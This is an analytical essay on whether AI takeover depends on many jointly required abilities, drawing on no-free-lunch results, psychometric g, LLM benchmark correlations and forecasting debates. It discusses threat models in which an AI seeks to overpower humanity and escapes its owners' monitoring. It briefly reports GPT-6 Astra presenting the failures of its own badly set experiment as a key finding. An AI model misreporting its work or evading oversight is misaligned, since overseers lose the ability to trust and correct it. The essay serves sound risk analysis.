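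The result assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, and nobody believes that about the actual world. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Goldblum and colleagues make the objection precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Regular data have short programs, but for a string of random bits, the probability that some program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). The chance of saving even 21 bits is thus less than one in a million, however long the string. Averaging over all possible problems therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, which nobody can learn. When Goldblum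 and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of real datasets, however, they could use the networks to compress the labels far below the size that random labels would need.

They also tested whether one kind of learner suits unrelated subjects. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, arranged the numbers as if they were pixels, and gave them to networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' errors that accounted for most of their performance. The language model GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to number sequences that simple rules could generate, and even untrained networks of the same type did so. If most real problems have some simple structure, a learner biased towards simple answers has an advantage on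 many of them.

The theorems also give specialists no advantage, since a specialist's average over all possible problems is 50% too. If the averaging theorem showed that an AI can't learn both chemistry and persuasion, it would also show that no human can learn either subject. The theorems do establish that a learner succeeds only when its assumptions fit the problem. This rules out the unlimited form of acquisition, in which a mind could learn anything, but Yudkowsky had already conceded that with his hash example. The evidence about shared structure also doesn't guarantee success on any particular item, especially one such as a code designed to look like noise.

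A looser argument about trade-offs sometimes goes by the same name. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says that "You cannot optimize every dimension" and that a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. This is a claim about engineering with limited resources, and it may well be true. The essay replies that an AI doesn't have to be the best possible at everything, only far enough ahead of people at the things that matter. An AI could also avoid some of the constraints on human brains, which have to stay cool, run on little energy and fit through the birth canal. And where two styles of thinking interfere with each other, an AI might switch between them. These are good reasons to doubt that humans are near the limit, but they don't show how far beyond humans an AI could get.

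### Experiments, time, materials and other people

Some requirements are for data or computing power rather than ability. However clever an AI is, it can't have the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A film of a falling apple shows how quickly the apple falls, but not that it also pulls on the Earth. If the data fit several answers, thinking longer won't show which is right, and the thinker needs a different measurement. Other problems have answers that are fixed in principle but take too much computation to find. Exact quantum calculations for more than a few atoms can take impossible amounts of memory, so chemists use approximations and test them in the laboratory.

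Faster thinking shortens only part of a project, because experiments take time. Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Hanson that a week seems short only to humans, since a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in that time. But suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for results. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two days but still wait four years, so the whole project would go only two and a half times as fast.

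The natural reply is that a better thinker could choose more informative experiments, run several at once, or use simulations to discard bad ideas. If it needed only a quarter of the waiting time, the project would take about a year. How much time it could save depends on the field. Nobody can learn a drug's ten-year effects in a week by choosing patients more cleverly, though a good early indicator might make the ten-year trial unnecessary.

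Materials raise a similar difficulty. *There are no free lunches* grants that they could be the main limit on a young AI trying to improve itself, because the physical world is slow. It then assumes that the AI has somehow obtained what it needs and goes on to discuss thinking. That is reasonable in an essay about cognition, but obtaining the materials is still a requirement, and an estimate has to assign it a probability.

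Much of what an agent needs belongs to other people, who can refuse or resist. An AI that learns from human writing begins with the results of past cooperation, but it would still need some cooperation from others. Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that large-scale cooperation depends on institutions such as property rights, and that AIs would not want to threaten the institutions that kept the peace among them. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to leave humans out. Unlike a shortage, an opponent notices what the agent is doing and makes the next step harder.

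Intelligence helps meet every requirement in this group. A more capable AI would waste less material and win more people over, so the chances of meeting these requirements rise together to some extent. The requirements most directly limit acquisition, but they also limit bypass, since the substitutes may all need the same energy and equipment.

### Two targets and the question of all-round excellence

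The bullseye framework, a sceptical argument about AI takeover, combines several of these points. Its two targets are values safe enough that an AI doesn't want to overpower humanity, and the capability to do so. An AI with neither the wish nor the capability to take over is a flawed tool, and one with just the capability is a powerful helper. If an AI has the wish but not the capability, it will fail, and its failure will warn the world. Only an AI with both brings disaster. The sceptic expects developers to achieve safe values before any AI becomes capable of takeover.

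Supporters of the framework accept that the two probabilities may be correlated. A weak AI might not want to attempt a takeover because it can see that it would lose. An early failed attempt would also make the next one harder, because people would respond with regulation, monitoring and safety research. Critics answer that if a weak AI doesn't end the world, somebody will build a stronger one. Supporters reply that defences may improve faster than the AIs do. But that is a further requirement in the sceptic's own argument, and it needs a probability too.

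One argument that general intelligence will be rare draws an analogy with sport. The winner of a triathlon is usually not a champion swimmer, cyclist or runner, and a relay team of three champions would beat any triathlete. Similarly, teams of specialised AIs, perhaps managed by another AI, might outperform any generalist. But a good triathlete still beats almost everyone else at all three sports, so whether generalists lose depends on how good their competitors are.

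In a discussion of the framework, one participant argued that to take control of the world, an agent would have to be close to the best in many broad fields, such as strategy, persuasion, engineering and running large organisations. Since no human comes near this, the participant thought an AI probably wouldn't either. Another replied that companies will want AIs to be good at these things, and that abilities improve together in general-purpose AI. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. The first participant answered that abilities are correlated in humans too, but the chance of finding one person in the top 0.1% of workers in every field is tiny. The participant compared the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to growing from ten years old to twenty, which improves every ability, although adults still specialise.

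If eight fields were independent, the chance that a given person was in the top 0.1% in all of them would be 10⁻²⁴. Correlation between the fields makes the chance much higher, but the sceptic is surely right that such people are extremely rare. The comparison with growing up, however, helps the other side more. Few if any ten-year-olds lead their age group in every school subject, but an ordinary adult can beat nearly all ten-year-olds in most of them. Differences within a group are therefore weak evidence about what happens when one group moves well ahead of another.

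When pressed, the sceptic agreed that unspecialised AIs could eventually pass the most capable humans, but maintained that no single AI would be far better than all humans and all other AIs. The two participants had therefore been estimating different things. Being better than people at persuasion, for example, can become easy as AI improves, but being better than rival AIs as well stays hard as long as they improve too. Requiring an AI to outdo its rivals also assumes that they will oppose it rather than help it.

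An AI may not need to be near the best at everything. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers the possibility that different kinds of intelligence combine badly. In its hypothetical example, one system scores 100, 5 and 5 on three abilities and another scores 5, 100 and 5, but joining them gives only 21, 21 and 5. If so, it argues, the most dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow ability. The other abilities would still be required, but at a much lower level.

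### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that AIs and humans can't be ranked on one scale, though both participants came close to assuming they can. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An agent's intelligence is more general if it can do this across a wider range of goals and environments. Since there are very many goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them, general intelligence has many dimensions and no single true score.

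Suppose one system scores 90 at engineering and 20 at persuasion, and another scores 50 at each. With equal weights, the first averages 55 and the second 50. If persuasion counts three times as much as engineering, the first averages 37.5 and the second still averages 50. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither weighting is the right one, and that the choice becomes even more arbitrary with thousands of abilities.

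They call AI's intelligence strange, meaning only that it is unlike the familiar human kind. Humans share a brain design and an evolutionary history, so one ability can be a fair guide to another. An AI with a different design may do the same task by different means and fail in different places. In their example, researchers can make an image-recognition program misidentify a picture by altering it in a way that no person would notice. Later experiments found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Humans are also fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

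Because of this difference in design, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad abilities from success at one task. Their warning counts heavily against the claim that an AI already has those abilities, but much less against the claim that it can acquire them, because their definition lets an agent count as capable of a task even if it fails at the first attempt. They also expect humans to keep some advantages as long as the two kinds of mind differ in design, but this helps a sceptic only if those advantages are in abilities on the list.

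Even without a single scale, one system can also be better than another. If a system scores higher on every ability that matters to an outcome, it ranks higher under any weighting, however arbitrary. Weights matter only when each system scores higher on some ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single score loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. How weak they are in AI systems has to be measured, because the definition of intelligence can't settle it.

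## Evidence on whether abilities rise together

Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how strongly mental abilities correlate in people, and AI researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models. In both cases, abilities tend to rise together. Supporters and critics of the universal-tool view disagree about how strong this tendency is and whether it comes from one thing that a capable AI would have or from several things that it might lack.

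### The g factor in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained it. Psychologists can calculate g as the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, known as the first principal component. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores.

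A share of that size corresponds to moderate correlations. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. That is 10% for ten unrelated tests and 55% for ten tests that correlate at 0.5. A share of 40–60% on ten tests therefore implies an average correlation of roughly 0.33 to 0.56.

The finding that abilities rise together is robust. Krakauer cites research in which g scores from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and g predicted education, health and performance at work. John Carroll's survey of the field arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. The lower levels matter for a list of requirements because g accounts for only about half of the variation in test scores, so two people with the same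 g can still differ a lot in particular skills.

### Why people's scores go together

Spearman thought of g as a "mental energy" that every task draws on. Later researchers have suggested that g comes from processing speed, the efficiency of nerve cells, or a particular network of brain regions. If one of these explanations is right, anything that improves the common cause will improve every ability that relies on it. The universal-tool view depends on something like this being true of AI.

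But test scores can correlate without a common cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of a large number of small mental elements. Suppose there are 100 independent elements and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no element is used in every test. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is similar but gives a larger role to processes that many tests share, such as holding several things in mind at once. A person weak in one of these processes will do badly on many tests.

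Mutualism, a theory that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations between abilities by how they develop. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen one another. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. In Thomson's theory, process overlap and mutualism, some form of psychometric g exists but psychological g does not. All three predict positive correlations in people, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. The theories have different implications for AI. If Thomson was right, abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine with different elements. Mutualism resembles the claim that an AI could acquire the abilities it lacks, because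 each ability helps it acquire the next, though this takes time. If process overlap is right, a single weak process could limit most of the abilities on a sceptic's list at once.

Human data also cover differences within one species, so Yudkowsky counts IQ results as only minor evidence. Measurements of AI systems are more direct evidence.

### Language models as test-takers

Researchers run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. The method finds shared patterns in the scores whether or not models think as people do.

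*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early study of 591 models, found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. The general factor accounted for 94% of the variation in the models' total scores, compared with a figure in the mid to high 80s for people. The difference may be partly because the models' tests had a median of 300 questions. Longer tests give more reliable scores, but people would get tired taking them. Ilić and Gignac doubted that this was the whole explanation.

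Newer studies have found the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks using software tools. The main results come from the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed a larger set of models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer analysed a much smaller set on five.

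| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four shares are higher than the usual figure for people. The studies used slightly different methods and very different samples, so the order of the rows doesn't mean much.

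Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. A common way to decide is parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variance than their counterparts in a table of random numbers of the same size. By this test, Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* each found one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found up to three, the largest of which explained almost 70% of the variance. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found five. Maimon and colleagues used a different rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight. Zhu points out that the number depends on the rule as much as on the data.

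A more practical test is whether the smaller factors help predict anything. Zhu hid one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So the average predicts most of what the three factors can, at least on these benchmarks.

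Other benchmarks give less support to summarising a model's ability in a single number. *DEPART* (2026) analysed scores on tests in many languages. On tests of language understanding, 67% of the variance came from overall differences between models. On tests of reasoning, 46% came from particular models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular benchmarks. These deviations were typically about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference between a model's overall level and the average. A model's overall reasoning ability therefore predicted rather little about its score on any one reasoning test.

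### The effect of release date and size

Some of the correlation between benchmarks exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, vocabulary correlates strongly with running speed among children aged five to fifteen because older children are ahead in both, but the correlation might disappear if all the children were exactly ten.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the models' scores on the general factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because the sample is small, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than twice as large. Zhu reports that a similar adjustment by Kearns, for model size, lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. The general factor is weaker after these adjustments but remains.

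Krakauer split models by period and found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. This could mean that abilities are starting to vary more independently. But the later group contained only four models, and with four models the first component always accounts for at least a third of the variance. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

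Whether to remove the time trend depends on the forecast. A forecaster should remove it when using only mathematics scores to guess which of two models released this month will negotiate better. Someone guessing whether an AI in ten years will have every ability on a sceptic's list should mostly keep the trend, because progress that raises all the abilities together makes the requirements positively correlated.

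It is unclear whether the trend extends to abilities that nobody has tested. The models share a basic design and much of their training data, which might improve all their abilities. Krakauer adds that companies work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Sceptics' lists include abilities such as amassing resources unnoticed, which is hard to grade and which no popular benchmark tests. Correlations among published scores are weaker evidence about such abilities.

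### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2025 placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has one number for its capability. Each benchmark has one number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

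S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability matches difficulty.

This makes it possible to compare models even if they took different tests, but it relies on the strong assumption that a model with a higher capability number has a higher expected score on every benchmark in the index. If a model leads in mathematics but trails in programming, the formula can only treat that as error around the expected scores.

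Such models exist. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch also calculates scores for separate subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are only a few points, so the overall index may still summarize AI progress since, say, 2023 well. It is a worse guide to which leading model will meet a particular requirement.

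### Uneven results in late 2026

AI researchers call a system "jagged" if it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models as performing at expert level on many difficult tasks while failing at some that most people find simple. Several measurements from autumn 2026 fit this description, though they are not all evidence of the same thing.

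Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on the index. If each model had a single level of capability, two models at the same level should have done about equally well. Chance may account for some of the gap, because the test is small; an October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But a much larger test also found uneven abilities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

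In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's AI agents succeeded at 79% of their assigned tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's figures are compatible with a perfect correlation between abilities, so they don't prove that abilities fail to rise together. If every model scored exactly 54 points lower on serving code than on monitoring, the two scores would still correlate perfectly across models, because correlation measures whether scores move together, not how high they are. Epoch's formula can produce the same gap from a single capability number. With a slope of 1, a model scores about 79% on a task whose difficulty is 1.3 units below its capability, and 25% on a task 1.1 units above it. Epoch's result, by contrast, is evidence against using one number for everything, because the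 gap is between two models that the index rates as equal.

If an AI's abilities rise together but some start far behind, it may eventually meet every requirement on a list, though it's unclear when it will meet the hardest one. If its abilities don't rise together, it may keep improving for years without meeting one of the requirements.

### Six abilities at even odds

Correlation between abilities can change an estimate substantially. Suppose a future AI would need six abilities for a task, and each has a 50% chance of being good enough. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all six are good enough is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. If they are perfectly correlated, either all of them are good enough or none are, so the chance is 1/2.

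If the abilities are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve) and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all six suffice is exactly 1/7. That correlation is close to what Kearns found after adjusting for size.

To see why, call the amount by which an ability exceeds the necessary level its margin. An ability suffices if its margin is above zero. Write the six margins as

C + E₁, C + E₂, … , C + E₆

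where C is a part that all six share and each E belongs to one ability alone. Let C and the six E's be independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero. Half of the variance in each margin then comes from C, which makes the correlation between any two margins 0.5. (For normally distributed quantities, the averages, variances and correlations determine everything else, so building the margins this way loses no generality.)

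The first ability suffices if C + E₁ is above zero, that is, if E₁ is greater than −C. All six suffice if every E is greater than −C. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −C has the same distribution as C. So −C and the six E's are seven independent draws from one curve, and all six abilities suffice exactly when −C is the lowest of the seven. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1/7.

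The chain rule gives the same answer. With n abilities the chance that all suffice is 1/(n + 1), so it is 1/2 for one ability, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. Dividing each of these by the one before gives the conditional probabilities:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7

Each ability that proves sufficient is evidence that C is high, which makes the next one more likely to suffice. If the first five suffice, the probability that the sixth does is about 86%, up from 50% for the first. A sceptic who uses 50% throughout therefore puts the probability that all six suffice at about a ninth of the correct value, while someone who assumes perfect correlation puts it at three and a half times the correct value.

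The table below adds a correlation of 0.79, which is the average Zhu found between benchmarks before adjusting for date. It also adds a harder case in which each ability has only a 10% chance of being sufficient.

| Correlation between abilities | All six suffice, if each has a 50% chance | All six suffice, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 0.79 | 27% | 2.3% |
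| 1 | 50% | 10% |

In the harder case, treating the abilities as independent when their correlation is 0.5 makes the answer too low by a factor of about 4,000. But even with a correlation of 0.79, the correct answer is less than a quarter of the 10% that perfect correlation would give. Strong correlations are therefore enough to discredit a very small answer obtained by multiplying, but they don't show that six demanding requirements amount to one.

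The example also suggests that P(R|G), the chance that an AI meets the whole list given that it has general intelligence, depends on how much general ability "general intelligence" implies. Let C be the AI's general ability, with even odds again for each item. Once C is fixed, the six abilities are independent. If C is exactly average, each ability has a 50% chance and the chance of all six is only 1/64. If C is one standard deviation above average, each has an 84% chance and the chance of all six is about 35%. At two standard deviations, the chance of all six is 87%. Two people who both say an AI "has" general intelligence may have very different values of C in mind, and so very different values of P(R|G).

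### Thresholds and things outside the mind

A correlation across many systems doesn't show that any one of them meets every threshold. Ten models' scores on six tests could be perfectly correlated, rising from 10% on every test for the weakest model to 60% for the strongest. If the task requires 65% on each test, no model can do it. If the tests differ in difficulty, perfect correlation means that a model that passes the hardest test passes them all. For example, if five perfectly correlated abilities each have a 50% chance of being sufficient, the chance that all five are sufficient is also 50%. Adding a sixth with a 10% chance lowers the chance that all are sufficient to 10%.

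Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work show that a model can score well on a task without finishing it. In the October round, the leading models met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier items. On every task, the models' work would have been rejected or needed revision if a human had submitted it. A single mistake can ruin a study even if its plan is competent and its code is tidy. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

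The checklists are themselves lists of requirements, because a model passes a task only if its work meets every item. If a checklist had ten independent items and a model met each with 65% probability, it would pass about 1% of the time. At 82%, Fable 5.2's average in November, it would pass about 14% of the time. Real items are probably correlated, so the actual pass rates would be higher, but these figures show how a model can improve a great deal and still fail nearly every task. A model can also start passing a task quite suddenly. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

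Some definitions of AGI are easier to meet than a list of requirements. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and says that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Because this definition requires only "most" tasks, a system can meet it while lacking an ability that a particular plan depends on. The definition also leaves out dealing with other people and with the physical world, both of which appear on lists like Kruel's.

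A shared factor also doesn't supply resources outside the mind. Benchmark scores measure what models do after someone has provided computers, electricity and software tools. Suppose the six abilities are perfectly correlated, and an AI has a 50% chance of having them all. If the plan also needs a factory, and an AI with all six abilities would have a 20% chance of getting one, the chance of meeting every requirement is 10%. No further evidence about correlations between abilities will raise that chance above 20%.

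In robotics, a model's success can depend heavily on the tools it is given. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but the same kind of model can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when it supervises a controller that engineers have already trained. A sufficiently capable AI might train the controller without engineers, but it would still need a robot.

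## The case for listing requirements and multiplying their probabilities

People tend to find a detailed story easier to believe than a plain claim, although each detail is one more thing that could be false. Sceptics suspect that many predictions about AI benefit from this tendency, and they usually list the requirements to correct for it. When they multiply the probabilities, correlations between abilities can make the estimate much larger.

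### Linda the bank teller

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told participants about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability. The list, reproduced in Rapaport's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* (2007), includes "Linda is a bank teller" and ends with "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that in a shorter version with only these two statements, 85% of respondents picked the second as more likely.

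They can't be right, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explain the mistake by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so the longer statement seems to fit her better, even though it is true in fewer cases. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* notes that knowing statistics made little difference to how often people made the mistake.

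The main criticism is that participants may have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", because it appeared next to the longer statement. Suppose 100 bank tellers fit Linda's description and 60 of them are active feminists. Participants who read it that way would be comparing 40 women with 60, and would be right to pick the larger group. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* includes the reply that most bank tellers probably aren't active feminists, even if they demonstrated as students. But that is a guess, and participants might reasonably have guessed otherwise.

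Tversky and Kahneman gave a better answer by showing some participants the longer statement and others the shorter one. Among 86 people who each ranked five statements, the longer statement had an average rank of 3.3 and the shorter one 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. These participants had no reason to read "and not a feminist" into the shorter statement. None of them broke a rule of probability, since none ranked both statements, but the result supports the explanation that people judge by resemblance. The test is also closer to how people read forecasts, because they usually see the detailed version without the plain one beside it.

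Sceptics conclude from the experiments that added detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. Detail does lower the probability, but the experiments don't show by how much. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and 60% of bank tellers like her are active feminists, the probability of both is 3%. If 99% of them are, it is 4.95%, so the extra detail barely lowers the probability. Someone who wants to show that a detailed forecast is very improbable still has to estimate how much each detail lowers its probability, given the ones before it.

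### Requirements that every route shares

In 2011, Kruel criticized an argument that seemed to escape this problem. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, held that an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement by an AI) could happen in many ways, so its probability didn't depend on any one detailed story. A draft that Kruel quoted in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* compares it to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. The draft also cites earlier work by Tversky and Kahneman for the claim that people underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. Each side could therefore accuse the other of a bias that Tversky and Kahneman had described.

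Kruel granted that there might be many ways for AI to be dangerous, and looked for what they had in common. All of them needed artificial general intelligence, and all of them needed it to improve itself explosively. These were the counterparts of the money and the open shop that Mary needs whatever her reason for shopping. (Kruel added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog.)

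Kruel's next argument was weaker. He argued that "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" look simple only because the words are vague. Defining them precisely, he said, would require more terms, which would bring in more speculation, and everything in the final description would have to be true at once. But a precise definition doesn't add conditions to a claim that already implied them, and it often contains alternatives. Defining "buying something" as paying by cash, by card or on credit makes the phrase longer but doesn't make Mary less likely to buy something.

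Kruel wrote a mock mission statement to show how beliefs can accumulate, using ideas he attributed to people around the institute. It involved building a self-improving AI that would work out what humanity wants and trade with superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse. He said that taking it seriously meant accepting four things together, including an intelligence explosion and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. One commenter doubted that this kind of trade requires many worlds, or that the institute's main thesis depends on the trade. The mission statement was improbable, but the institute's worry about AI could be justified even if most of the statement were wrong.

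### Naming the requirements and putting numbers on them

One commenter drew practical advice from the objection that any such claim can be written in either form. The commenter suggested that Kruel put the argument into conjunctive normal form, a list of requirements that may each be met in several ways. For Mary, this would be "(hungry or thirsty or in need of a coffee machine) and (has money) and (the shop is open)". Once all the alternatives are inside the brackets, a reader can count the requirements that are left.

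Another commenter thought Kruel hadn't described the requirements in enough detail to argue that the risk was low, and had only left that possibility open. The commenter spent ten minutes listing requirements and came up with four. The first three seemed at least 98% likely, and the fourth was the problem the institute was trying to solve. If each 98% is conditional on the items before it, the first three have a joint probability of at least 94%, so including them barely lowers the estimate.

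A third commenter wanted Kruel to state and defend his own probability instead of pointing to the general difficulty of arguing under uncertainty. If Kruel thought there was only a 5% chance that a smarter-than-human AI would improve itself, the commenter argued, he should say so.

Kruel distrusted numbers based on argument alone. He said that if there were no studies of particle accelerators, a convincing blog post might lead him to give a powerful accelerator a 20% chance of destroying the universe, which would be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Someone replied that 20% is a good estimate at that stage if one in five equally convincing warnings turns out to be right. This is a fair defence, but it also means that a little research could change the estimate enormously.

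In June 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, commented on an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky recognized that such lists are easy to abuse, since anyone can rephrase a prediction to sound like "the product of indefinitely many conjunctions". He still made a conjunctive argument himself, saying that the institute's work would be useful only if many questionable things were all true. According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he thought he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy, including how to deal with conjunctions, than about computer science.

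Splitting a prediction into steps doesn't change its probability if the numbers are right. If a prediction with a 50% chance is split into ten equally probable steps, each step has a conditional probability of about 93%. Karnofsky was also judging whether to recommend donations, and more things have to be true for a donation to help than for AI to be dangerous. In the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked whether this team, at this time, was capable of building the tools that Tallinn wanted. AI could be very dangerous even if the team wasn't capable of building them.

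### Hanson's unlikely assumptions

In 2023 Hanson made a conjunctive argument against the fear that a single AI will suddenly improve itself and kill everyone. In the scenario he described, an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. The AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent that pursues goals, and these goals change radically as it grows. Its owners don't notice, even though they test and monitor it closely because it is profitable. Hanson put the probability of all this at much less than 1%, because the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions".

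Hanson judged the assumptions by experience with earlier technologies. Sudden large advances are rare, and so are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. Something that is all three must be rarer still. This is a better basis than intuition alone, but he gave no figures for the separate assumptions. The figures wouldn't have to be very low to make the joint probability small, since six assumptions with a conditional probability of 46% each have a joint probability of about 1%.

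The result depends on how many of the assumptions are necessary. One commenter pointed out that the AI's goals needn't change as it grows, because they could be wrong from the start. Dropping that assumption and keeping 46% for each of the others gives about 2%. Hanson's figure covers only this scenario, and a disaster that developed slowly or involved many AIs would need a different list.

Liron Shapira, who takes the danger very seriously, objected to judging the assumptions by past trends. He argued that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, people should work out what the explosion would do, and it wouldn't matter that the economy had never changed so fast before. He also thought that some of Hanson's assumptions would follow almost automatically from superintelligence. A superintelligent system that wasn't already an agent would need only a small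 modification to become one, and it could build its own productive economy from scratch.

Hanson answered that an AI becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown its rivals, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good point about conditional probabilities, because anyone who assumes superintelligence when estimating the owners' chances must also count the probability of reaching it. Another participant replied that the owners might fail for ordinary reasons, since companies were already training models without knowing what they could do. Someone else mentioned Heartbleed, a critical flaw that went unnoticed for about two years in encryption software used across much of the internet. These examples make the owners' failure more plausible, but they don't make the other assumptions more likely.

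### Marcus on AI 2027

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, applied the argument to a much more detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* gives a timeline in which AI automates AI research and far surpasses humans during 2027. In one of its two endings, companies keep racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a slowdown gives people enough time to make the leading AIs safe.

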